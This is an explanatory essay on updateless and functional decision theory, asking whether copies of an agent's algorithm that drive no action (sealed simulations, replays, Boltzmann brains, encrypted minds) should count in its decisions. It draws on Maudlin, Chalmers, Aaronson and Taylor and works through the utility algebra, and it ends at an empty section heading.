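# Copies of an agent's algorithm that cause no action, and whether they should count in its decisions

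## Choosing the output of an algorithm that runs in many places

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its possible actions. Its textbook problems involve one agent with one body, such as a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the theory ranks the options by their likely results. But when the agent is a computer program, or anything else that chooses by a definite procedure, the same procedure can run in more than one place. An engineer may install it in two robots, a forecaster may run it ahead of time to predict what the robots will do, and a researcher may run it inside a sealed simulation and discard the result. Some of these runs move an arm or spend money, and others have no effect. According to one family of decision theories, an agent chooses for all the runs at once, so anyone who holds such a theory has to say how much weight to give the runs that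 have no effect.

### An algorithm and its instances

Suppose two machines side by side run the same program, which receives a picture from a camera and returns either *press* or *do not press*. The program is an algorithm, an abstract rule that fixes an output for each input. An *instance* of the algorithm, or copy, is one physical process that runs it on a given input. Each machine faces a button and has a mechanical arm as its *actuator*, the device that carries out the chosen action. Pressing the left button earns the machines' owner $5, and pressing the right button costs the owner $8. The two cameras deliver identical pictures.

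Two instances are running, but the programmer can choose only one output for both. If the program returns *press* on this picture, both arms move and the owner loses $3; if it returns *do not press*, the owner loses nothing. While the pictures are the same, no program can secure the $5 that pressing on the left alone would earn, so looking only at the left machine would lead to the wrong recommendation. If the numerals 1 and 2 are painted above the buttons, the program can tell the machines apart, and the rule "press on seeing 1, do not press on seeing 2" earns $5. A rule like this, which assigns an action to every input the algorithm might receive, is called a *policy*.

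### Four views of what a choice changes

Decision theories differ over what an agent should imagine changing when she weighs an option. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969, shows this difference, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through it with numbers. An agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has since left.

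Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent considers what her physical act would cause. Her act cannot change what the predictor has already put in box B. Whatever the chance *p* that box B is full, she expects $1,000,000 × *p* from taking it alone and $1,000 more from taking both, so she takes both. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), she considers which act would be the best news. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she would be 99% confident that it was full and would expect $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes only box B.

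*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose in that paper, has the agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. A good predictor must have some accurate model of the function. When the agent supposes that the function returns "one box", she therefore supposes both that her hand goes to box B and that the predictor's model very probably gave the same answer the day before. Her expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

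The figures match those of EDT, but she calculates them differently, and in other cases the two methods recommend different actions. Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary disease to show this. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Under the standard version of EDT, the agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under FDT she smokes, because the lesion does not model her reasoning and so would be the same if she decided differently.

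Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the link between agent and predictor, which is missing in the lesion case. Two physical systems are linked in this way when they compute the same function, so that both results would be different if the function's output were different. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Their colours are not linked in this way even if both are pink, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, what a scribe copies from a calculator's display depends on the calculator's result both causally and subjunctively.

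*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which predates the paper on FDT by eight years, also has the agent choose the output of an algorithm. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the physical world as a large program that calls the agent's algorithm, S, as a subroutine. On receiving an input, the agent finds every place where the world program calls S with that input, and returns the output that makes the whole program run in the way the agent most prefers. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls S twice, once in the predictor's forecast and once when the agent is in front of the boxes. Dai also counts subroutines that are logically equivalent to S, so the agent's choice is the same even if the predictor's model of it is written differently.

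Many philosophers reject the one-box answer. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), defends taking both boxes even in a variant where both are transparent, because doing so is certain to yield $1,000 more than taking one. He argues that one-boxers' greater wealth does not make them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what people choose, not how they reason, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They acknowledge a gap in their own theory, however. If a function returns "one box" on some input, it is logically impossible for it to return anything else on that input. They have no general method for reasoning about what would follow if it did, and they describe working out which things depend subjunctively on which as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

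### The updateless rule

UDT in its usual form has the agent choose the policy *p* with the highest value of

EU(*p*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, *p*), summed over all worlds *w*.

Here P(*w*) is the probability the agent gives to world *w* before any observation, and U(*w*, *p*) is the utility of the outcome of *w* if the agent's algorithm follows policy *p* everywhere it runs in *w*. The two machines with numbered buttons make up a single world with probability 1, so the formula just compares four policies. Pressing on 1 alone is worth 5, pressing on neither is worth 0, pressing on both is worth −3, and pressing on 2 alone is worth −8.

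*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives a more general version. The agent supposes that its algorithm implements a given policy, assigns a probability to each complete history of all the world programs on that supposition, and averages utility over those histories. The shorter formula is enough when the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another. If the agent cannot work out exactly how a world would run under *p*, U(*w*, *p*) is itself an average.

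P(*w*) stays fixed when observations come in, which is why the theory is called updateless. Dai illustrates this with the counterfactual mugging puzzle. A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and Omega predicts perfectly. Paying leaves the agent with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves $100 either way. An agent that follows the formula therefore pays, even after seeing heads. An agent that first ruled out the tails world would compare $0 with $100 and refuse. FDT is close to UDT on this point. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, an observation determines which output the agent varies but does not remove any possibilities from the agent's model.

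Dai's first version chose one output for the input at hand, and a later version chose the whole policy. Choosing the policy helps when, for example, the owner of the two machines wins a prize only if exactly one arm moves. A program that considers input 1 by itself has no good way to work out what pressing there would imply about input 2. If it assumes that the outputs match, neither choice wins. If it assumes that they differ, both choices look equally good, but the instance at the other button breaks the tie in the same way, so both do the same thing and the owner loses the prize. A program that compares all four policies finds two that win and picks one by a fixed rule, so each instance follows the same policy and exactly one arm moves.

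### Finding the agent in a physical world

To work out U(*w*, *p*), an agent has to know how the world *w* depends on its algorithm's output. This is easy enough if the world is a program with visible calls to S, but physical worlds have no such labels. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent should imagine changing the logical output of its algorithm rather than the physical output of one piece of hardware. To do this with a map of what depends on what, the agent must be able to distinguish algorithms from the physical processes that implement them. It might not recognise a twin whose code was written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a form of UDT that does not need to locate these instances. The agent looks for a formal proof that if its algorithm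 returned a certain action, the world would reach a certain outcome, and such a proof accounts for the algorithm's instances wherever they are. Such proofs may not exist where chance plays a part, so the method does not cover every case.

A similar difficulty arises for belief. Standard mathematical ideals of learning place the learner outside the world it studies. In the best known, Solomonoff induction, a predictor weighs every computable environment, favouring simpler ones, and receives data from the true one through a single channel. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, uses a game to show what this leaves out. An agent may take one of ten prizes from a box. It could take all ten by cracking the box with a very long calculation, but a thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of every prize if the agent gives off too much heat. An agent that models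 itself as outside the world cannot represent the fact that its own thinking warms the box.

Rob Bensinger wrote a series of posts on this problem, under the name *naturalized induction*. An agent that models itself as part of the physical world may describe that world in terms of particles or fields, but it receives its data in a different format, such as patches of colour. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Bensinger argues that the agent cannot test its theory against its data without a further assumption that links them. A *bridge hypothesis* is such an assumption, which the agent holds with some probability and can revise. It specifies which part of the physical model carries the agent's percepts and actions, and how.

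Bensinger's example is an imaginary reasoner, Cai, that believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. The tiles are black, white or gray and change by fixed laws. Cai sees only colours, four at a time, which it assumes come from the four neighbouring tiles. On one hypothesis, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta, but the laws of the grid need several exceptions to fit what Cai has seen. A rival hypothesis has a very simple law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap places and nothing else happens, but on it gray tiles to the north look cyan. Both hypotheses fit the data so far but predict different futures. The agent therefore has to trade simplicity in the physics against simplicity in the bridge from tiles to perceived colours, and it can go too far in either direction. Bensinger remarks that a complicated enough bridge would even let one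 maintain that the universe is a single apricot.

Bridges can also run outward, linking a decision to the behaviour that follows from it. For a robot with a working arm, the inward and outward links lead to the same machine. An instance without an actuator may receive exactly the right percepts but have no behaviour for the outward link to reach. Philosophers and theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat such an instance as possibly being itself. It is also uncertain how far UDT needs bridges. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger says UDT is the only framework he knows of that might not need them, since it has no hypotheses to update, but he leaves the question open.

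### The question

In cosmology, a *Boltzmann brain* is a conscious configuration of matter that forms by random fluctuation and usually vanishes within moments. The most troublesome versions have false memories of an orderly past. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll 2017) explains that such brains could outnumber ordinary observers if the universe undergoes the right kind of fluctuation and lasts vastly longer than its present age. In principle, one of them could run the same algorithm as a person on Earth, on the same input, and vanish before its decision had any effect.

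In a more ordinary case, a copy of the algorithm runs where its output moves nothing. Suppose the two cameras again deliver identical pictures, but someone cuts the cable to the right-hand arm. The right-hand machine still runs the program, but its output now stops at the cut. This raises two questions. The first is whether that instance still bears on which output is best, which is a question about U(*w*, *p*). The second is whether the program, given that picture, should allow for the possibility that it is running on the machine with the cut cable, which is a question about belief and bridges.

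## Kinds of copies whose output moves nothing

A cut cable is only one way for an algorithm to run without moving anything. To compare the others, suppose that the program from the two-machine example is now far more elaborate. It still takes in a camera picture and returns *press* or *do not press*, but it gets from one to the other by simulating, in detail, the brain of a person who looks at the picture and makes up her mind. Five physical processes go through the program's steps on the same picture:

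1. A robot stands at a live button. If the program returns *press*, the arm presses and the owner earns $5.
2. A predictor runs the program on her own computer the day before, to learn what the robot will do, and treats the owner accordingly.
3. A researcher runs the program as a sealed simulation, on a computer with no screen and no network connection, and wipes the memory without reading the result.
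4. An engineer has recorded every internal state of the robot's run. A device in a locked room replays the recording from start to finish.
5. Somewhere in a very old universe, a Boltzmann brain seems to see the picture and disperses before its decision can affect anything.

Four questions bring out how these processes differ.

| Process | Does its output drive an actuator? | Does anything else outside it depend on its output? | Does it carry out a computation? | Could it have experiences that matter? |
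|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Yes | Yes, for example what a bystander sees | Yes | Yes, if a simulated brain can |
| Predictor's computer | No | Yes, how the predictor treats the owner | Yes | Yes, if a simulated brain can |
| Sealed simulation | No | Hardly anything | Yes | Yes, if a simulated brain can |
| Replay | No | Hardly anything | No, if computing requires the ability to respond to other inputs | Disputed |
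| Boltzmann brain | No | Hardly anything | Yes, if each of its states produces the next | Probably, if it lasts long enough |

A copy is *unlinked* if its output drives no actuator. The predictor's computer, the sealed simulation and the Boltzmann brain are all unlinked. An unlinked copy is *inert* if its output also changes nothing that anyone values outside the computation. The predictor's computer is not inert, because the owner gains or loses depending on what it returns, and any theory on which the agent chooses an algorithm's output must account for this. The sealed simulation and the Boltzmann brain are nearly inert, as is the machine with the cut cable if nobody inspects it.

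The definition of inertness leaves out the copy's own experiences, which occur inside the computation. An agent might care about those experiences for their own sake, even if nothing else in the world changed. The replay is harder to classify because it is doubtful whether it is a copy.

### Running the program again and playing back a recording

If the researcher runs the program twice on the same picture, both runs go through the same states and return the same answer. A device that plays back a recording of the first run goes through the same sequence of states. Someone who watched only that sequence could not tell the second run from the playback. Changing the picture would reveal the difference, because the program would process the new picture while the device would repeat the recording.

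Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a device small enough to check by hand. It has two internal bits, *x* and *y*, and receives one input bit at each step. The new *x* is the old *y*. The new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input is 1, and otherwise 0. The output is *x*. Suppose both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1. The outputs, including the starting value, are 0, 0, 1, 0. A second run on the same inputs gives the same outputs, and so does a player that stores those four digits and shows them in order. But if the first input had been 0, the device would have shown 0, 0, 0, 0, while the player would still have shown 0, 0, 1, 0.

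This difference matters for an old dispute about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them). Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. We can divide seven minutes of the rock's history into one-minute intervals and call whatever physical states it passes through in the odd minutes "A" and those in the even minutes "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton should.

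Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched only a *trace*, the states that the automaton visits on one run. An implementation must mirror every transition in the automaton's rules, including those that the run never uses. If the automaton takes inputs, the physical system must also be one that *would* have moved to the right state if it had received a different input. The rock and the player both fail this condition. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

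Responding correctly to every input is still not quite enough to count as running the algorithm. Kanai and Ma also consider a lookup table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs. The table correctly shows 0, 0, 0, 0 when the first input is 0. But if someone resets *y* from 1 to 0 in the original device after the first step, the third output changes from 1 to 0, because *y* was about to become *x*. The table may have no part corresponding to *y* that could be reset. Chalmers deals with similar cases by requiring that each component of the automaton's state correspond to its own region of the physical system. A formal theory would have to settle how much internal detail a process must share with an algorithm to count as running it, but a playback of one run fails even the easier test of giving the right outputs for other inputs.

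By Chalmers's condition, then, a second run of the press program is a second instance, and a playback is not.

### Maudlin's idle machinery

Under this condition, whether a process is a computation depends partly on what it would have done in circumstances that never arise. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that this refutes the view that having an experience is just a matter of running the right program.

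Maudlin starts with a machine, Klara, that runs such a program. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. For one run, Maudlin works out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do at each. He rearranges the troughs so that the ones Klara visits are side by side in the order of the visits. Where the run returns to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough and joins the two with a pipe so that they fill and empty together. A simple arm can now travel along the row from left to right, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara would have. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, and Maudlin says that it processes no information.

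Maudlin next restores the missing responses. He puts a float in each trough and runs a chain from each float to a spare copy of Klara. A wooden block between the gears holds each spare still, in the state the program should have reached by that point. If a trough holds the wrong contents, its float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The spare then takes over and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the assembly Olympia. It responds correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it runs the program. But when the troughs hold what Maudlin expected, no float moves and every spare stays still. The arm just travels along the row, as it did before he added the floats and spares.

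Maudlin concludes that three claims cannot all be true:

- Running the right program on the right data is sufficient for a given experience.
- Nothing has experiences unless it carries out a nontrivial computation.
- What a system is physically doing during a period settles what experiences it has in that period.

Olympia has the experience if running the program is sufficient for it, and the arm alone lacks the experience if a nontrivial computation is necessary. But Olympia and the arm alone have the same physical activity, so these conclusions conflict with the claim that systems with the same physical activity have the same experience. Maudlin keeps that claim and rejects the claim that running a program is sufficient.

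Two variations make it harder to argue that the extra machinery must change the activity. In one, Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare, touching nothing. The spares would now jam if released, so Olympia no longer runs the program, even though the metal affects nothing that happens. In the other, the chains slowly rust while Olympia repeats the same run. If running the program gave her a toothache, the toothache would have to stop when the chains became too weak to pull out the blocks, even though no chain ever moves.

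Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a similar case with five cortical neurons and two input nodes. Green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activates one node and makes only one neuron fire. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and replayed it in two ways. One replay overwrote whatever the neurons were doing. The other worked like a voltage clamp, a laboratory device that monitors a neuron and injects current only when its voltage departs from a set value. When they showed green light again with the clamp on, it injected no current, and the neurons drove one another as before. Under red light, though, the clamp would have forced them into the green pattern, so the network could no longer respond to anything but green. If its computation depends on what it would do on other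 inputs, the network had lost its original computation even though the clamp had done nothing to it.

Gidon and colleagues think this challenges the idea that consciousness arises from computation. But someone who holds that idea can instead reject the premise about physical activity and say that an experience depends partly on what a system is able to do. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) include the problem in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to digital consciousness. They point out that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, already counts inactive parts. They also say they disagree among themselves about the survey's arguments.

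Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness remains possible. Bishop (2002), by contrast, argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over any finite period every open physical system implements the trace of a program running on a given input, and concludes that no functional account can explain feelings. Chalmers says only that Maudlin's argument needs its own in-depth treatment.

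This leaves the question about experiences open for the replay in the locked room. It affects the question about computation less, because Maudlin's argument depends on the premise that the bare arm does not carry out the program. Anyone persuaded by him still has reason to distinguish playbacks from second runs.

### What a playback depends on

A playback may not be an instance of the algorithm, but it still reflects the algorithm's output. If the program had returned *do not press* when given the robot's picture, the engineer would have recorded a different series of states, and the device in the locked room would now be replaying it. This is an ordinary causal connection from the robot to the recording to the device. The device is like the scribe who copies a calculator's display, whereas a second run of the program is like the second calculator.

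The example with numbered buttons shows why an agent has to distinguish a playback of its program's run from an instance that is running the program. There the best policy was to press on seeing 1 and not on seeing 2, which earned the owner $5. Now suppose the right-hand machine has no program, and its arm just follows a recording of the left-hand machine's run. Under the same policy both arms now press, and the owner loses $3. What the program would return on seeing 2 no longer matters, because nothing runs it on that picture. An agent who mistook the playback for an instance that sees 2 would still expect the policy to earn $5. The agent should count the playback as one more consequence of what the program returns on seeing 1.

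As this example shows, a playback can have an actuator. An earlier thought experiment in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) involves recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it, then forcing the same neurons to fire in the same pattern. Her motor neurons fire along with the rest, so she presses the button again. During the replay, the recording equipment makes each neuron fire, whereas in the original experience one neuron's firing caused the next. According to the paper, this brain is not cut off from the world as an isolated piece of living brain tissue is, because the light shaped the recording and the replay moves her hand. The replay in the five-copy case moves nothing only because the engineer chose not to connect it.

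The voltage clamp combines a second run with a playback. When the green light is showing and the clamp is on, the neurons produce the response themselves, but the recording would have forced the same response if they had not. If the network's rules gave a different response to green, both the recording and what the neurons do now would be different. An agent choosing the response to green therefore doesn't need to know whether this counts as a second run or a playback, since the result depends on her choice either way. The distinction could still matter to whether anyone sees green a second time.

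Boltzmann brains need a similar distinction. In one kind of fluctuation, matter falls by luck into the structure of a brain, which then works normally for a moment, each state producing the next. This is a short run of the algorithm, and it reflects the algorithm's output just as a computer's run does. In a much stranger kind, each state is a separate accident that happens to match the program's next step. This sequence is neither a run of the program nor a recording of one. If the program had returned a different answer, the accidents would have been the same and would no longer have matched it. Only a brain whose own structure produces each state from the last is a copy, and "Boltzmann brain" refers to that kind from here on.

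### Logs, waste heat and operators who might look

Sealing a simulation completely is difficult. Suppose the researcher forgets to wipe the memory, and ten years later a historian finds the word *press* in a log and changes a chapter of her book because of it. The simulation was never inert, even during those ten years, because an agent that follows the updateless rule compares complete histories of the world, and the changed chapter is part of that history from the start. The delay itself makes no difference, although an agent that cares less about the distant future would give the effect less weight. If the historian reads the log and puts it back without acting on it, the output changes only her beliefs, and the copy is inert unless somebody values that change.

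Heat and running time require more care, because they come mostly from running the program at all. The sealed simulation uses electricity and warms the room whichever answer it returns. Because these effects are the same for both outputs, they give no reason to prefer one. Only a difference between the outputs' effects could do that. If returning *press* takes a millisecond longer, the next job on the computer starts a millisecond later, though normally nobody would care about that delay.

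Someone might care, however, if a sensor were nearby, as in Soares's game with the heat-sensitive box of prizes. The damage there depends on how long the agent calculates, not on which answer it reaches. An engineer choosing between two programs would have to consider this even if both returned the same answer on every picture.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the researcher reads the simulation's result before wiping it, and that she will send the owner $200 if it is *press*. Returning *press* is then worth an extra $2 on average through the simulation, compared with $5 through the robot. If the chance that she looks is one in a million, the extra value through the simulation is a fiftieth of a cent. There is no particular probability at which the simulation becomes sealed. Her decision to look may also depend on the result, for example if the computer sounds an alarm whenever the program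 returns something unusual.

Redundancy can make a copy look inert when it is not. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a computer that runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors, and he asks whether this would create three consciousnesses. Suppose a vote like this controls the robot's arm. If an engineer switched off one run, the other two would still agree and the arm would move as before. But all three runs use the same program on the same picture, so if the program's output were different, all three votes would change and so would the arm's movement. The test for an inert copy should therefore be whether anything would change if the algorithm's output were different, not whether anything would change if someone removed one run.

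Aaronson also describes what may be the nearest thing to a perfectly inert copy. A quantum computer simulates a brain and then reverses every step, which returns the simulation to its starting state and erases the answer. He wonders whether the simulated person has the same thoughts twice or has no experiences at all. He explores the view that a conscious system must continually turn microscopic fluctuations into lasting, copyable records, though he does not claim to know that it is correct. On this view, a fully reversed run would involve no experiences because it leaves no such records. Every conscious copy would then leave some trace on its surroundings, though the trace might be far too slight for anyone to care about.

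Even an ordinary sealed simulation changes something, if only the electric charge of a few memory cells before the researcher wipes them. Whether that change counts depends on what the agent wants. An owner who cares only about money can ignore it, but for a collector who wants the word *press* to occur an even number of times in her archive, a simulation that only writes to the archive may matter more than the robot does. The same physical process can therefore be inert for one agent and not for another. It can also be almost inert, when its effects are very unlikely or worth very little. Calling a copy inert without qualification means that its output makes no difference that anyone values, which is usually an approximation outside thought experiments.

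### An output that nobody can read

Encryption can hide a computer's output without sealing the computer. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. To someone without the key, the computer seems to turn random strings into other random strings. Aaronson asks whether a brain simulation run this way would produce consciousness if the only key were in another galaxy. He credits the thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker.

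Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that a homomorphically encrypted mind would probably be conscious. She assumes that an ordinary digital computer can be conscious and that no physically possible computer could break the encryption. She begins with a case in which the decryption key is next to the machine. An employer might encrypt simulated workers, let them do their jobs, and then decrypt the finished work. Since the employer gets the same result as from an unencrypted run, Taylor finds it dubious that nobody experienced doing the work. She treats the encryption as one more layer of software, like a virtual machine.

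Taylor next imagines moving the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year from the computer. It seems arbitrary to say that consciousness disappears at any particular centimetre. Finally, she imagines destroying the key. If that ended the experiences inside the computer, they would depend on an event a light-year away that the simulated person cannot observe. Taylor concludes that the computation is probably conscious even if no key exists. One can reject the argument's starting point by denying that the encrypted workers are conscious even when the key is at hand. One can also accept that consciousness depends on distant events, but she thinks this leads to worse problems.

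If the encrypted program is the press program, each of the same steps brings it closer to being inert. With the key beside the computer, the program is like the sealed simulation whose operator might look. With the key a light-year away, nobody near the computer can learn the answer for at least a year. Once the key is gone, the output still makes a physical difference, because the memory holds a different string of bits depending on whether the program returned *press* or *do not press*. But no feasible calculation can recover the answer from that string, so nobody can react to *press* as such. The running time cannot reveal the answer either, because if it did, the encryption would have failed.

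Someone might still use the raw string for another purpose, such as the random numbers in a lottery. The copy would then have a large effect on the world, but an agent choosing the program's output couldn't use it to influence who won, because it couldn't tell which answer favoured which ticket. The lottery would therefore give the agent no reason to prefer either answer. Taylor also considers the possibility that someone guesses the key long after its destruction. That person could read the answer and act on it, so the copy would not have been inert, but the chance is so small that it would hardly affect the agent's choice. If Taylor is right, the experiences inside the computer stay the same in all of these cases.

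The encrypted copy is also extremely hard to find. Taylor argues that even someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe could not feasibly work out what the simulated person believes. For the same reason, an agent that searched a physical model of the world for instances of its own algorithm could fail to recognise this one, even if the model included every memory cell of the computer running it.

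## Why inert copies drop out of the calculation

An agent that cannot find an encrypted copy of itself may not need to. If the copy's output affects nothing the agent values, the agent reaches the same decision whether or not it includes the copy in its calculation. This follows from the updateless formula with a little algebra, under assumptions that sometimes fail.

### Splitting the utility of a world

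In the formula EU(*p*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, *p*), the utility of a world depends on everything in it that the agent values, and much of that has nothing to do with the policy. We can therefore often write the utility as a sum of two parts:

U(*w*, *p*) = V(*w*, *p*) + C(*w*).

V(*w*, *p*) covers whatever would differ under another policy, and C(*w*) covers everything else. The expected utility of a policy is then

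EU(*p*) = Σ P(*w*) × V(*w*, *p*) + Σ P(*w*) × C(*w*).

The second sum is the same number for every policy. When the agent compares *p* with another policy *q*, that number appears on both sides and cancels:

EU(*p*) − EU(*q*) = Σ P(*w*) × [V(*w*, *p*) − V(*w*, *q*)].

An inert copy whose experiences make no difference to the agent can contribute only to C(*w*). Suppose the robot at the live button shares its world with *N* sealed simulations of the same program on the same picture. Each simulation uses one cent's worth of the owner's electricity whichever answer it returns. Pressing earns the owner 5 − 0.01*N* dollars, and not pressing earns −0.01*N* dollars. With a trillion simulations, the owner loses $9,999,999,995 if the robot presses and $10,000,000,000 if it doesn't, so pressing is still better by $5.

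The *decision weight* of a copy is how much the choice of output changes expected utility through that copy. In this example, the robot has a decision weight of $5 and each simulation has a decision weight of zero. Although the simulations outnumber the robot by a trillion to one, their total decision weight is still zero.

Brian Tomasik reasons similarly about science in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. Physicists have measured the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at 2.7 kelvin. If the true figure were 3.1, a large enough universe would still contain some brains that formed by chance with a memory of measuring 2.7. Tomasik says that a person with this memory should think of herself as all her copies at once and act as if 2.7 were correct. Her ordinary copies will then do useful things. The copies that formed by chance will be wrong,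 but this hardly harms them because they soon vanish.

### The eject button

*The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar*, posted anonymously on the forum LessWrong in 2010, uses a simpler case without copies. The writer is on a runaway train that is about to go over a cliff, and there are two buttons, labelled "eject" and "self-destruct painfully". Omega, here an all-knowing and truthful being, announces a 50% chance that both buttons are fake, in which case the writer will die whatever happens. The writer ignores this possibility and presses "eject", and would do the same if the chance were 99% or impossible to estimate.

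The post gives no utilities, but simple ones show why this is right. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, leaving the pain aside, and let *f* be the chance that the buttons are fake. Then

EU(eject) = (1 − *f*) × 100 + *f* × 0,

EU(self-destruct) = (1 − *f*) × 0 + *f* × 0.

The buttons' expected utilities differ by 100 × (1 − *f*). The difference is 50 when *f* is 50% and only 1 when *f* is 99%, but "eject" is better for every *f* below 100%. If going over the cliff were worth −1,000 instead of 0, both expected utilities would fall by 1,000 × *f* and the difference would stay the same.

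The writer's general rule is that one can safely ignore any possible state of the universe in which one's actions are irrelevant to one's utility. This follows from the algebra above. In a world where no action matters, V(*w*, *p*) is the same for every policy, so the world adds nothing to the difference between any two of them. The writer applies the rule to the possibilities of being a brain in a jar, a simulation or a Boltzmann brain. The writer sees no way to work out how likely these are, and the rule makes it unnecessary to do so.

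However, the rule applies to whole states of the universe, and a Boltzmann brain may share its universe with a person on Earth whose decisions matter a great deal. An updateless agent should therefore keep that universe in its calculation, even if most of its copies there are inert, and drop only the inert copies' part of the utility.

An agent can also safely ignore a state only when ranking the options at hand. A passenger who learns that *f* is 99% has good reason to be sad. If a mechanic on the train offered to repair fake buttons for a fee, the passenger would need to know *f* to decide how much to pay, because this new option would make a difference when the buttons are fake.

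### Costs, experiences and averages

The cancellation fails if the choice makes things even slightly worse in the worlds the agent wants to ignore. Suppose that reaching the eject button takes effort, which lowers the passenger's payoff by 2 whether or not the button works. Ejecting is then worth 100 × (1 − *f*) − 2, and the passenger should do it only if *f* is below 98%. At 99%, the expected benefit is 1, which is less than the 2 lost to effort.

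The cost of running copies can cause the same trouble. Suppose each sealed simulation uses an extra ten-thousandth of a cent of electricity when the program returns *press*. Ten million simulations then add $10 in costs, more than the $5 the robot earns, so the owner does better if the program never presses. The number of copies can also depend on the policy. If the researcher simulates only programs that press, and each run costs a cent, 500 simulations use up the robot's $5. Boltzmann brains don't raise this problem, because nobody pays to run them.

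A copy's experiences can also depend on what it chooses. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Anthropics made easy?* that anyone who might vanish in the next microsecond should ignore that possibility, because her actions would have no consequences if she did vanish. (He later marked most of the post, including this part, as obsolete.) A commenter objects that some copies may last longer. For example, an agent might have to choose between an hour of lifting weights, which is beneficial later, and an hour of eating chocolate, which is enjoyable immediately. Lifting weights might be worth 10 to a copy that survives, and eating chocolate 1 to any copy. If one copy survives and *N* others dissolve at the end of the hour, lifting weights is worth 10 in total and eating chocolate is worth 1 + *N*. Chocolate is better if there are more than nine short-lived copies and the agent cares about all copies equally.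 Another commenter would lift the weights anyway, because he cares far more about the versions of himself that aren't Boltzmann brains.

Adlam (2024) makes that kind of preference explicit in *Against Self-Location*. She considers an agent who bets on whether she is a Boltzmann brain, knowing that all her copies will bet the same way. The agent weights each copy's winnings by how much she cares about that copy, then adds them up. Adlam thinks it is reasonable to give Boltzmann brains a weight of zero, since most of them vanish before they can enjoy their winnings. An agent who does so will always bet that she is not a Boltzmann brain. But Adlam also argues that rationality does not require these weights, so the brains drop out of the calculation because of what the agent values. *Boltzmann brain decision theory* points out that if an agent instead adds up the happiness of every brain, the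 happiness of Boltzmann brains can dominate her decisions.

The algebra also requires the agent to add the inert copies' contribution to the rest. Someone who wants to raise average welfare does not value worlds this way. Suppose she can create either one person with a welfare of 10 or two people with a welfare of 6 each. If nobody else exists, the averages are 10 and 6, so she creates one person. Now add 1,000 inert copies, each with a welfare of 1 whatever it decides. The averages become 1,010/1,001, or about 1.009, and 1,012/1,002, or about 1.010, so she creates two people. The copies change her decision even though their number and welfare do not depend on it.

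*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains what happens as the unaffected population grows. In an infinite world of which we can affect only a finite part, someone who cares about average welfare should add up how far each affected person's welfare is above the average for the unaffected people. In the example, that gives 9 for the one person and 5 + 5 = 10 for the two. She still has to know how well off the inert copies are, but she no longer needs to know how many there are.

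### Infinitely many copies

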